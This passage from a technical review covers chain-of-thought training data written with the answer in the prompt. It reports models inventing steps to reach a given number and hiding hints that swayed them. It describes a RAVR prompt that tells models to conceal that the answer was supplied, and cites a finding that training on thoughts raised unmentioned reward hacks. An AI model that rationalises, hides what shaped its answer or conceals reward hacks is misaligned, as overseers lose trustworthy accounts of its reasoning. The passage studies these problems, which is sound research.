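It also assumes that a chain with a wrong step can reach the right number only by accident, but a model may be able to produce the number without reasoning. Mang and colleagues had their small model answer competition problems with no reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The 64 answers included the right one for 83% of the problems on which the model had written a miracle step, against 63% for the other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model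 had memorised many of these answers in training, but they acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. Puduppully and colleagues also got right answers without relevant steps. They trained a model on chains taken from unrelated problems, and it still answered 82% of new problems of familiar length correctly.

The argument from luck is much weaker once the answer is in the prompt. A model can invent something to cover the difference between any wrong number and the target, like the truck's stops, even when there are thousands of possible answers. The hint can also lead to valid chains, so the outcome depends on which happens more often. Suppose that without the answer, a model writes valid chains 10% of the time and 1% of its invalid chains reach the right number. About 8% of the chains that pass are then spurious. Now suppose that showing the answer triples the valid chains to 30%,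 but half of the remaining chains also reach 275. About 54% of the chains that pass are then spurious, even though the model solves far more problems properly.

A model has to be fairly capable to write a chain that reaches a given number. GPT-J almost never reached the number it was shown on GSM8K. For a stronger model, the best evidence comes from *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, where the number in the prompt was wrong, so no valid chain could lead to it. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote up to 12 chains for each of 2,220 word problems, in the role of a pupil who had reached the wrong number through one plausible mistake. The prompt allowed it to reply that the number was unreachable, but it can hardly ever have done so, since the study has 26,584 of a possible 26,640 chains.

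A judging model gave 67.3% of the chains the top mark for plausibility as a pupil's work. It gave 23.8% the lowest mark, mainly to chains that forced the ending to match the number in the prompt. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3, and she has 12 left. Claude correctly worked out that the package held 10. But the number in the prompt was 4, so Claude then wrote that the package held 10 − 6 = 4 because she had used 3 of her original spoons.

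The percentages show that a capable model can write a plausible derivation of almost any number it is given. They don't measure how often a model would make mistakes when asked to justify a correct answer, because these instructions asked for a mistake. Results are also poor when a model is shown the correct answer to a problem it has failed. GPT-4o rejected most of LLaDA's hinted chains, although some of those may also have failed to reach the answer.

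Hiding the end of a chain and having a model finish it, as Rao and colleagues did, reveals some of the forced endings. The Claude study did this with a small model trained to continue a pupil's work without correcting it, and the model reached the number in the prompt from only 42.9% of the chains. Part of the shortfall is due to the small model itself, which recovered the recorded answer from only 70.2% of the dataset's original pupil solutions.

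## Is the chain faithful?

A chain that runs smoothly to 275 may still give a false account of how the model got that number. Researchers use "faithful" for two properties, and a chain can have one without the other. The first is support, which means that a reader given the question and the steps, but not the answer, would arrive at the answer. The second is faithfulness in the strict sense, which means that the chain describes how the model really got its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) treats a failure of either kind as unfaithfulness. It separates chains built to justify an answer already fixed from chains whose steps have no real connection to the question or the answer.

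Suppose a model wrote each of the four truck chains with 275 in its prompt.

| Chain | Do the steps lead to its answer? | Does it report how the model got that answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes | Only if the model calculated 275 and didn't copy it from the prompt |
| Wrong | Yes, to 350 | Probably, since the prompt didn't supply 350 |
| Spurious | Yes, for a reader who accepts the stops | Almost certainly not, since the 75 is the gap between 350 and 275 |
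| Pasted | No, they lead to 350 | No, since "therefore" presents a copied number as a result |

The valid chain can support its answer without faithfully showing how the model reached it. A chain can also be faithful but give no support. For example, a model that wrote "I get 350, but the prompt gives 275, so I will answer 275" would be honestly reporting where its answer came from without deriving 275.

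Chains from rejection sampling avoid the worst of this problem because the model had only the question when it wrote them. They are as faithful as the model's ordinary chains, which are not always faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for rationalisation without planting hints, and found models that seemed to lean towards an answer because of the question's phrasing and then build reasoning to justify it. The rate reached 13% in one production model but was far lower in models trained to think at length.

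### A guide that copied the answer

The clearest measurement for answer-conditioned chains comes from the guide that Phan and colleagues trained with importance weights and then abandoned. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The rise is $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The guide's chain used the rise as the new value instead of adding it to the purchase price, calculated a loss of $10,000, and then gave 70,000 as its final answer. The question-only model wrote almost the same text but answered −10,000.

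Phan and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the guide's text departed from what the question-only model would write. They measured it in nats, where one nat corresponds to a probability ratio of about 2.7. The divergence was about 0.61 nats up to the final-answer section, a typical ratio of 1.8, and about 42.5 nats in the final-answer section given everything before it, a ratio of roughly 3 × 10^18.

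A guide that reasoned backwards would have changed the steps, and the answer would then have followed from them with few extra nats. In the truck example, exact conditioning raises the probability of the plus sign from 40% to about 92%. That change alone amounts to 0.61 nats, so the figure for the reasoning doesn't by itself rule out some use of the answer there. The evidence of copying is the 42.5 nats, which mean that the question-only model would almost never have given the guide's answer after reading the guide's reasoning. Exact conditioning on an answer that the model reaches 3% of the time takes only log(1/0.03), or 3.5 nats, over the whole chain.

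Both figures come from one training run, and the guide had learned from weighted samples, so they don't measure how often an ordinary model copies the answer when it is in the prompt. They are also averages, so the guide could still have worked backwards from the answer in some chains.

### Removing the answer, corrupting a step

Rao and colleagues' filter deletes the stated answer and has the model finish the chain without it, which can test whether the chain supports that answer. The house chain fails because the model would finish it with −10,000 instead of the stated answer. But the test can't detect unfaithfulness in the strict sense, since the valid truck chain passes whether the model calculated its answer or copied it.

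To find out whether a model uses its written steps, researchers interfere with them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice tests. They cut each chain off after every sentence and asked for an answer. In a separate experiment, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the chain, the model worked out 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%, so it had evidently used the altered step.

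The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the model relied on its chain where it could not answer well without one. Its accuracy on the algebra problems was 28% without a chain and 43% with one, while on the easiest science questions it was 96% either way. If they are right, putting the answer in the prompt should make a word problem behave more like an easy science question, because the model no longer needs the steps to answer.

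An answer-conditioned chain can be tested in the same way, with the answer left in the prompt. If we change the total time in the valid truck chain from 5.5 hours to 6.5, a model that uses its steps should write 325. If it still writes 275, it may have copied the number from the prompt or corrected the error. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) finds that reasoning models mostly withstand such tampering, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that they did not use the chain.

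*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents the model from correcting a corrupted step in writing by deleting every step after it. It also examines the model's internal states. On tasks that include arithmetic, a step's influence on the answer peaks at a particular point in the chain. A test that corrupts only one step could therefore miss the steps that matter.

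Even a clear result from these tests does not settle whether a chain is faithful. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may reach an answer early and still describe its reasoning truthfully, and that it may depend on its chain while omitting part of its reasoning.

### Supplying a wrong answer

The other common test gives the model a wrong answer and checks whether its answer and reasoning shift towards that answer. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) told small open models that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was correct. The hint raised the log-odds of that option by a roughly constant amount on average. (The odds are the option's probability divided by the combined probability of all the others.) A rise of 2, for example, would take an option from 10% to 45%, or from 50% to 88%. The shift persisted when the prompt described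 the source as inaccurate or warned the model not to trust it.

This matters for datasets with faulty answers, because a model might still argue for those answers after being warned that some recorded answers may be wrong. One of the models wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition", which faithfully reports very bad reasoning, but the influence is usually harder to see.

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer could sway a model without appearing in its chain. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions, and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying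 the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, so the exact percentages depend heavily on the classification method.

Most of these studies plant wrong or suspicious hints, whereas answer-conditioned methods supply a correct answer. Models may acknowledge the two at very different rates. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Some of that gap could arise because a model that solves a puzzle itself has no hint to report. Still, the gap suggests that acknowledgement rates for wrong hints overstate how often chains written with the reference answer in view would acknowledge using it.

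When asked, models can often report a hint that their explanations left out. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran more than 9,000 cases on 11 models, which almost never mentioned hints unprompted but admitted noticing them when asked. A model may also acknowledge the hint in its private thinking, which users don't normally read. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, looked at 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. More than half had no acknowledgement in the visible answer, but only 11.8% had none in either the answer or the private thinking. A pipeline that stores only the visible explanation can therefore lose the only acknowledgement of the hint.

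The model's internal activations may reveal the hint's influence when neither text does. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on these activations to detect when a model was arguing towards a hinted option. The classifiers did as well before the model had written a word as a language model that read the whole chain, and they did better than it once the chain was complete.

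Some researchers object to calling every omission unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain has to leave things out because it is a short account of a very large computation. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. The essay *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that a hidden hint often nudges the reasoning as it unfolds, and that the chain is not purely a story made up afterwards. Both points are fair. In the truck problem, a model might be uncertain whether to add or multiply the hours, and choose to add because 275 is in the prompt. The steps it then writes do produce its answer, but they leave out why it chose them.

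### Prompts that ask for a first discovery

Some methods explicitly instruct the model not to reveal that it was given the answer. In RAVR, Lin and colleagues give the model the question and the reference answer, and prompt it to write a first-person monologue that reads like "a genuine, first-encounter, real-time discovery". The monologue must not mention or hint that the answer was available, and it should include intermediate steps, checks and, where necessary, backtracking.

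At test time the model has only the question, and its reasoning is exploratory, with false starts and second thoughts. An explanation written from a known answer tends to be short and direct. Lin and colleagues want the two to sound alike so that training the question-only model on the explanations doesn't also force it into an unfamiliar style. When they removed the instruction, training became unstable, probably because of the change in style.

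The drawback is that the text misrepresents how it was produced. In one of their examples, the question is which renewable energy source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that it actually produces. The reference answer is geothermal. Given only the question, Qwen3-1.7B estimated 80–90% for hydroelectric power and 50–60% for geothermal, and chose hydroelectric. With the answer in the prompt, it estimated 40–60% for hydroelectric and 60–70% for geothermal, then raised the possibility that geothermal might exceed 80–90%. In its private thinking, it named the reference answer and wrote that it still needed to "figure out why". The monologue that followed contains none of this and is written as if the model had reassessed the options and verified that geothermal comes out highest.

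GPT-5 judged that the monologue showed no signs of relying on the answer, but it saw only the text, so it couldn't tell whether the model had used the answer. Lin and colleagues note that the new estimates were more accurate than the old ones, and the answer may have prompted better recall. But the estimates also moved in the direction the answer required, and the monologue doesn't show whether the recall or the shift came first.

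A second evaluation has a similar weakness. GPT-5.1 rated chains for the 85 hard questions from 1 to 5 on how far they seemed reverse-engineered from the answer. The answer-blind chains averaged 3.78, worse than the 3.17 for chains written with the answer, even though a model can't work backwards from a reference answer it has never seen. The rubric also counts unsupported leaps, and every answer-blind attempt at these questions had failed, so the score probably reflects poor reasoning more than use of the answer. However, 15.9% of the answer-conditioned chains received the most severe rating, compared with 4.0% of the answer-blind ones.

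Telling a model to hide the answer may even make it depend on the answer more. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tested the instruction to reason step by step without revealing the answer until the end, which is close to the one that Lee and colleagues used. They measured dependence in three ways:

- Word overlap is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain.
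- Dependence while writing is how much less uncertain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer.
- Recoverability is how much easier the answer is to predict once the chain is available.

The table gives rescaled scores, and lower means less dependence.

| Prompt | Word overlap | Dependence while writing | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown, no further instruction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
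| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Plan first, then reasoning | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The instruction slightly reduced the visible traces of the answer but increased the answer's influence on the writing. Peng and colleagues compare this to a person who is told not to think of a white bear and has to keep the bear in mind to avoid it. Their own method, in the last row, has the model first write an abstract plan with no values in it, such as "calculate the ratio". The answer stays in the prompt throughout.

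The white bear is only an analogy, and a high dependence score does not always indicate a fault. Exact conditioning would also cut the truck model's uncertainty at the operator, from 0.67 to 0.27 nats, even though the model could write every sampled chain without seeing the answer. The "answers" in this study were whole replies to chatbot users, which reveal much more than a number does.

Peng and colleagues also had two language models judge 500 chains in two passes, which nearly match the distinction between support and faithfulness. In the first pass, each judge saw only the question and the chain, and scored whether the reasoning could stand on its own. In the second, it also saw the answer, and scored how far the answer seemed to drive the reasoning. The instruction to hide the answer barely changed either score, but a version of the planning method with a specially trained generator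 improved both. The second score again reflects only how the chain reads, since the judges couldn't look inside the model that wrote it.

### Does training data need to be faithful?

A strong reply to all of this is that a training example only has to be valid. Pupils learn from textbook solutions that don't record how their authors found them. If a stored chain finds the truck's speed, adds the hours and multiplies, it shows a correct method that uses only the question, and a student model can learn that method whatever the generator did with the 275. Phan and colleagues report that even the spurious chains TRICE kept didn't seem to stop the model from improving on most tasks.

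For a chain whose steps someone has checked, the reply is largely right. But most pipelines check only the final answer, which is much weaker evidence for the steps if the answer was in the prompt. A monologue written to look answer-blind invites the reader to give it the wrong amount of credit. Developers can avoid this at no cost to style by recording outside the text which chains had the answer. That doesn't help with claims such as "I verify", which a student model may learn to write without doing any checking. (The related habit of stating the answer early has its own training cost.)

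Faithfulness also matters when people read chains to find out what a model is doing. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon on a small experiment in which training acted directly on the model's thoughts. The share of reward hacks (ways of cheating the scoring) that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The RAVR prompt works differently, but it also rewards text that conceals something the model used.

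Claims about repair also depend on faithfulness. If a model first answers 350 and then writes the valid chain after being shown 275, it has produced a correct solution. But a chain written to hide the answer's role is poor evidence of whether the model recognised the multiplied hours as its mistake.

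## Can the known answer repair a wrong solution?

The wrong chain for the truck problem works out the speed, multiplies the hours to get 7, and gives 350 as the answer. Someone who knows the answer is 275 could change this chain in three ways.

| What changes | Resulting chain | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| The final number | 100 ÷ 2 = 50. 2 × 3.5 = 7. 7 × 50 = 350. The answer is 275. | No |
| The whole chain | 100 ÷ 2 = 50. 50 × 3.5 = 175. 100 + 175 = 275. | Yes |
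| The first wrong step and whatever depends on it | 100 ÷ 2 = 50. 2 + 3.5 = 5.5. 5.5 × 50 = 275. | Yes |

The new chain may be enough for a developer who wants a good training example, but a model could write it without reading the failed attempt. Only the local correction identifies multiplying the hours as the mistake. It keeps the first line, corrects the second and reworks the third, where the multiplication was correct but used a wrong value, 7.

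Finding the first wrong step requires a rule for what counts as wrong. *InT* (2026), a method in which models propose changes to faulty solutions, has the model look for the first "critical error", a false statement or faulty inference that disrupts the reasoning and that no later step corrects. In the truck chain, "2 × 3.5 = 7" is a critical error, but it would not be if the next line withdrew it and added the hours instead. The model then either rewrites a step so that a student who continues from there avoids the mistake, or adds a step after the error that disputes and corrects it.

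### Working back through an expression

A known answer can locate an error if a program can run every step backwards. *Learning by Fixing*, introduced earlier, uses this method. It represents each expression as a tree in which every operator joins two branches. Its search, 1-FIX, starts at the top of the tree with the correct answer and calculates the value each part would need if everything else stayed the same.

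Take the wrong truck expression, (100 ÷ 2) × (2 × 3.5) = 350.

1. The whole expression should equal 275.
2. The right branch is 7, so the left branch would have to be 275 ÷ 7, or about 39.3. No single change to 100 ÷ 2 gives that.
3. The top operator joins 50 and 7, and no other operator makes 275 from them.
4. The left branch is 50, so the right branch would have to be 275 ÷ 50 = 5.5.
5. Within the right branch, the 2 would have to become about 1.57, or the 3.5 would have to become 2.75. Neither number is available. Changing the multiplication sign to a plus sign gives 2 + 3.5 = 5.5.

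The solver can use only the numbers in the problem, the constants 1, 2 and π, and five operators (+, −, ×, ÷ and powers). That allows 28 one-symbol changes to this expression, and only the change to a plus sign gives 275. The search order varies because the program first tries the changes it rates most probable. It stops at the first one that works.

When several changes to a solution produce the known answer, the order in which the program tries them matters. Suppose a problem asks how many apples there are in two bags of two, and the solver writes 2 − 2. The known answer is 4, which 2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2^2 all give. Multiplication fits the story. Addition fits if it combines the contents of the two bags, but not if it adds the number of bags to the number of apples in each. The expression is the same either way. Nothing in the story corresponds to a power. The known answer can't distinguish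 these cases, so the choice depends on the probabilities the solver already assigns. A solver that learned to add bags to apples would answer 5 for three bags of two. If the solver had initially written 2^2, the program would have left it unchanged because the answer was correct.

Many wrong expressions need more than one change. If 1-FIX finds no correction, the program changes one symbol at random and tries again, by default up to 50 times. The trained solver reached 52.5% accuracy with a limit of one such step, 59.4% with a limit of 50, and 59.6% with a limit of 100. After many random changes, the result is closer to a new expression than to a correction of the old one.

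The search also needs a limit on the length of expressions. Hong and colleagues allow between 2n − 1 and 2n + 3 symbols for a problem with n numbers, which is five to nine symbols for the truck problem. Without a limit, accuracy was close to zero. The known answer is useful here because the method has already ruled out most of the ways to reach it.

They tested the method on Math23K, a set of 23,161 word problems. All the figures below are for the same kind of tree-writing solver.

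| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (REINFORCE) | 15.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a memory of past successes (MAPO) | 20.8% |
| *Learning by Fixing* | 59.4% |
| Full expressions supplied | 74.3% |

The two reinforcement-learning methods also used only final answers, but they learned mainly from expressions that happened to be right, and an untrained solver produces very few of those. Fixing turns many of the wrong expressions into training examples, though it still scores 15 points lower than training on expressions that people wrote.

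Three annotators also checked the trained solver's top output on 500 test problems and judged 58.6% right, 40.6% wrong and 0.56% spurious. The solver wrote these solutions after training, for new problems and with no answer to work back from, so the 0.56% doesn't measure how often the fixes made during training were spurious. That rate could be higher. Hong and colleagues list preventing spurious solutions during training as future work.

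### New reasoning for failed questions

Free text has no such restrictions, and a program can't work backwards from a sentence to find out what an earlier one should have been. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the answer helps.

The pilot for RAVR is the best-known positive result. Lin and colleagues took 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times each and gave the model the reference answers. One question was how the acceleration of free fall changes, and the answer was that it is constant. GPT-5 accepted the model's new reasoning for 28 of the 50 questions. The reasoning had to have sound logic, coherent steps and the right conclusion, with no obvious sign that the model had been given the answer.

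This shows that a small model can often produce acceptable reasoning for a question it has repeatedly failed. It isn't evidence that the model can repair its failed reasoning. The prompt contained only the question and the answer, so the model wrote each accepted chain from scratch, without seeing its earlier attempts.

The result may not carry over to arithmetic either. The questions came from CrossThink-QA and were mostly about facts and concepts. A model that reads "geothermal energy" in its prompt can recall relevant facts, but the number 275 gives it little to recall that would help with a calculation. The only judge was another language model, which was also given the reference answer. With 50 questions, a pass rate of 56% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

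The pilot also lacks a control. Eight failures in a row don't rule out a later success, so the model would probably have solved some of the 50 questions with more attempts, even without the answer. A fair comparison needs fresh attempts both with and without the answer.

In the follow-up on 85 failed questions, the model wrote at least one valid chain with no visible dependence on the answer for 62.4% of the questions within eight tries. But GPT-5.1 judged only 273 of the 680 chains (40%) valid, and only 218 of those showed no visible dependence on the answer. Someone who took one chain per question without checking it would therefore get an invalid chain more often than a valid one.

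The nearest equivalents on word problems are STaR and the test of hinted chains from LLaDA. In STaR, rationalisation supplied chains for only 0.5% of the GSM8K training problems. The hinted chains from LLaDA did much better. Both also tested whether a model could write a new chain.

### Solving, recovering and finding the mistake

In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) separately tested solving, recovery and error recognition in privileged teachers, which are copies of a model that see a worked solution and guide a copy that doesn't. The teachers were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with thinking mode on. Because the teachers saw worked solutions, the results are closer to an upper limit on how much a bare answer could help than to a measurement of how much it does.

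For the solving test, they began with 2,242 problems from the hardest level of MATH and kept, for each model, those it failed in all 12 attempts. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed the failures. This left 111 problems for the smallest model, 44 for the middle one and 35 for the largest. Each model then made four fresh attempts with the problem alone, four with the worked solution to a different problem, and four with the right solution. The unrelated solution controls for the possibility that any solution-like text in the prompt would help.

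For the recovery test, the two judges marked the earliest error in wrong solutions to problems from OpenThoughts, a collection of reasoning data. The model solved each of these problems in some attempts but not in others. Qiu and Agarwal cut 50 solutions per model just after the error and had the model continue. A continuation counted as a success only if it repaired or abandoned the error and reached a valid solution.

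| Test and model size | Problem only | Unrelated solution | Right solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 1.1% | 40.5% |
| Solving, 4 billion | 1.1% | 1.7% | 64.2% |
| Solving, 8 billion | 0.0% | 1.4% | 58.6% |
| Recovery, 1.7 billion | 48.5% | 41.5% | 74.5% |
| Recovery, 4 billion | 66.0% | 51.0% | 88.5% |
| Recovery, 8 billion | 63.0% | 53.5% | 88.5% |

The right solution helped a great deal in both tests. The unrelated one helped in neither, and in the recovery test it made the models worse by 7 to 15 points. Given only the problem, the models still recovered from about half to two-thirds of the errors, so a study without that control would have credited the solution with all 74.5% or 88.5%.

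Some of the improvement in solving came from copying, although the prompt told the models not to copy or paraphrase. GPT-5.6-Sol compared pairs of responses without knowing which one came from a model that had been given the solution. In 105 pairs on the MATH problems, it confirmed that the response written from the problem alone was wrong and the other was right. Of those right responses, 35 closely reproduced the supplied solution, and 48 justified their own reasoning well enough to stand alone. Only 12 kept the wrong response's approach and fixed a local error in it, and these weren't strictly corrections, because the model had written the two responses separately.

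The same audit gave much better results on OpenThoughts, where 35 of 40 confirmed improvements stood alone and only four were close copies. These proportions are rough because the judge confirmed only 40 of the 150 pairs that an automatic check had selected. One plausible reading is that models copy more when the problem is far beyond them, which is where developers would most like to use a known answer.

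Qiu and Agarwal then tested whether the models could recognise an error. For each model, they made 200 pairs of openings from OpenThoughts solutions. Each pair came from a single solution, with one opening stopping before the error and the other after it. The model had to decide whether each opening contained a visible error, without solving the whole problem. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the result with the problem alone and the second is the result with the worked solution.

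| Model size | Accepted the sound opening | Flagged the wrong opening | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 56.0% / 65.0% | 23.0% / 25.5% | 9.5% / 13.0% |
| 4 billion | 78.5% / 82.0% | 14.5% / 13.0% | 9.0% / 6.5% |
| 8 billion | 86.0% / 89.0% | 18.5% / 16.5% | 14.0% / 12.5% |

Even when given the solution, the models missed between 74.5% and 87% of the wrong openings. None of the changes in the last column is distinguishable from zero. Accepting every opening would give an average accuracy of 50% across correct and wrong openings, and the models averaged 45%, 48% and 53% with the solution. The test had no condition with an unrelated solution, but that control would be needed only if there had been a gain.

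A repeat on MATH showed the same pattern. When the solution was supplied, the share of pairs in which a model got both openings right went from 12% to 22% for the smallest model, from 18% to 16% for the middle one, and from 24% to 12% for the largest. There were only 50 pairs per model, and all three changes could be due to chance. Recovery in the repeat rose to between 92.5% and 97.5%, but it was scored by checking the final answer, so it also counts continuations that just copied the supplied answer.

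These recognition scores probably understate how well the models detect errors. Between 3% and 21% of replies in the main test didn't give one clear verdict, and those count as wrong. More importantly, without a solution the models flagged at most 23% of wrong openings, yet in the other test they recovered from at least 48.5%. They evidently drop some errors while continuing that they don't report when asked. Still, the solution raised recovery by 22 to 26 points and barely raised recognition. Qiu and Agarwal suggest the simplest explanation, that the model solves the problem again with the solution as a guide and doesn't need to identify where the earlier attempt went wrong.

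A bare answer should help even less in finding the mistake. A worked solution to the truck problem contains the line 2 + 3.5 = 5.5, which a model can compare with 2 × 3.5 = 7 in the wrong solution. Given only the answer 275, the model can tell that some line leading to 350 is wrong, but not which one. This agrees with Ling and colleagues' finding that giving models the correct final answer hardly changed how well they graded solutions with planted errors.

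### Correcting one step without the answer

If finding the error is the hard part, another approach is to leave out the final answer and focus on the faulty step. In *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much a single correction helps once something else has located the error.

Li and colleagues' main test was a puzzle in which a model starts with a stock of resources and applies conversion rules until it reaches a goal. The model logs each state it reaches and marks it as new or visited, and a program checks every entry. In 767 failed attempts by four Qwen3 models, the first error was marking a new state as visited or a visited state as new. The researchers kept everything before that error and had the same model continue four times under each of three conditions.

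| Help at the first error | Successful continuations |
|---|---|
| None (resampling from just before it) | 16.5% |
| Whether the state is new or visited | 44.5% |
| The complete corrected entry | 45.4% |

Resampling from just before an error keeps the good steps, but the model often goes wrong again. Giving it one of two words at the right place provided nearly all the benefit of a full correction. That hint contains much less information than a final answer usually does, but it applies directly to the faulty step.

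Li and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on 100 harder, expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-6 Astra located the errors and wrote a minimal correction for each. Another model audited 48 of them and agreed with 87.5% of the locations, but with only 78.6% of the corrections at those locations. Li and colleagues excluded corrections that gave away the answer, then concentrated on errors that the models tended to repeat when given the same step as a separate short question. These errors made up only 15.55% of the total.

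On GPQA-Diamond, correcting one such step raised the success rate from 17.1% to 41.5% for Qwen3.8-27B and from 4.5% to 27.3% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rates rose only from 5.1% to 5.9% and from 3.7% to 7.4%, respectively. The GPQA-Diamond figures come from 41 and 22 cases, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The gain is probably larger there because both models normally solve more than 89% of GPQA-Diamond and can usually finish once they are past the error, whereas they make further mistakes on the harder questions.

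By that reasoning, local correction should work well on school word problems. Once the truck chain has 5.5 hours, only one easy multiplication remains. The difficulty is finding the line that needs correcting and working out the correction.

A model can also learn to fill a gap between two steps known to be sound. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, removed consecutive steps from verified solutions and trained a model to write them back. The training text puts the later step before the missing steps, so the model can use the steps on both sides of the gap as it writes. When the system is used, one model drafts a solution and a program finds its first failure. The gap-filling model then replaces the steps between the last sound step and the next one that the program can verify.

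Cheng and colleagues report that this corrected 73.8% of the initially wrong solutions at the hardest level of MATH. "Corrected" can't mean ending in the right answer, because overall accuracy would then be at least 73.8%, however many drafts were right at first, and the reported accuracy is 53.7%. The repair rate must measure something narrower, perhaps whether the patched text passes the program's check. Switching off the repeated repair loop lowers accuracy by only one point, to 52.7%.

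The method could be adapted to use a known answer. In a wrong chain, everything after the error may depend on it, leaving no sound later step to aim for, as in the truck chain. The model could aim for the reference answer instead and fill in the steps between "50 km/h" and "275 km". But nearer targets worked better. Accuracy was 53.7% when the model aimed for the first verifiable step after the error, 52.4% for the second and 50.8% for the third. The final answer is the most distant target, and unlike an intermediate step, it doesn't show how to solve the problem.

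### Tests on word problems

Few studies directly test answer-guided repair on word problems. A good test would give a model its own failed chain, with and without the reference answer, and check whether the new chain is valid and whether it corrects the original mistake.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar set-up on GSM8K. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite solves each problem in structured steps, with a calculator for the arithmetic. When it fails, the repair prompt contains one candidate step, the steps before it, the wrong final answer and the correct one. The model has to make a minimal change that fixes the logic of that step alone. The prompt gives the correct answer "for reference only", and the model may not use it directly.

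That instruction can't guarantee that the model ignores the answer, and the choice of step affects which repairs are possible. If the candidate is the second step of the truck chain, 2 × 3.5 = 7, replacing × with + repairs it. If the candidate is the third step, 7 × 50 = 350, there is no honest local repair, because the step is correct given the 7. The model would have to invent something like the 75 kilometres of stops to reach 275 by changing only that line. A final-answer check would accept both changes, so it might locate the error in the wrong step.

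*RESCUE* (2026) also uses GSM8K and prompts the model to make minimal corrections, preserving every valid step and changing only what is necessary. This is the right instruction for local repair. The record for each problem includes the correct answer. Measuring what the answer contributes would require running the same prompt on the same failures without the answer, and again with the answer to a different problem, as Qiu and Agarwal did with worked solutions.

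The condition without the answer matters because models can correct some failed word problems without help, as Haiku did in Rinberg and colleagues' experiment. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) goes further towards local repair without using the reference answer. Its method, CROP, keeps a chain up to the first step that looks too risky and sends the rest for repair.

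A separate scoring model rates the risk of an error at each step. CROP sets its threshold using n chains whose errors are labelled, picking the highest value at which (1 + the number of kept openings that contain an error) ÷ (n + 1) stays within a chosen limit. With 99 labelled chains and a limit of 5%, at most four of the kept openings may contain an error. If new chains resemble the labelled ones, the chance of keeping an error is then at most 5% on average. On GSM8K at that limit, CROP kept 81.6% of steps, against 77.9% for a rule that accepted or rejected whole chains, though the margins of error overlap. Cheung and colleagues also report more accurate repairs than standard alternatives on most of their six datasets.

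One of their GSM8K examples shows a successful repair. James has 30 fire cards, 20 grass cards and 40 water cards. He loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards. The task is to find the chance, to the nearest per cent, that a random card is a water card. The original chain correctly found 90 cards at the start and 32 water cards after the loss. It then calculated the new total as 90 + 14 = 104, without subtracting the 8 lost cards, and gave a final answer of 31%. The risk score at that step was 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so CROP kept only the first two steps. The repaired chain calculated 90 − 8 + 14 = 96 and reached the correct answer, 33%.

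Knowing the answer of 33% in advance would have narrowed the search here, but not to a single correction, because 32 water cards out of a total of 96, 97 or 98 rounds to 33%. A model that reread the question could find the 8 missing cards and correct 104 to 96, but one that worked only towards the answer could just as well subtract 7 cards that James still has.

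## Fine-tuning on answer-conditioned chains

Most developers who put the answer in a prompt do so to generate training data, and they normally add chains that pass the final-answer filter to the training set without further checks. This assumes that a chain with the right answer is a good example regardless of how the model came to write it. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption by training two copies of one model on the same problems, with chains that differed only in the prompt used to generate them.

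### One change to the prompt

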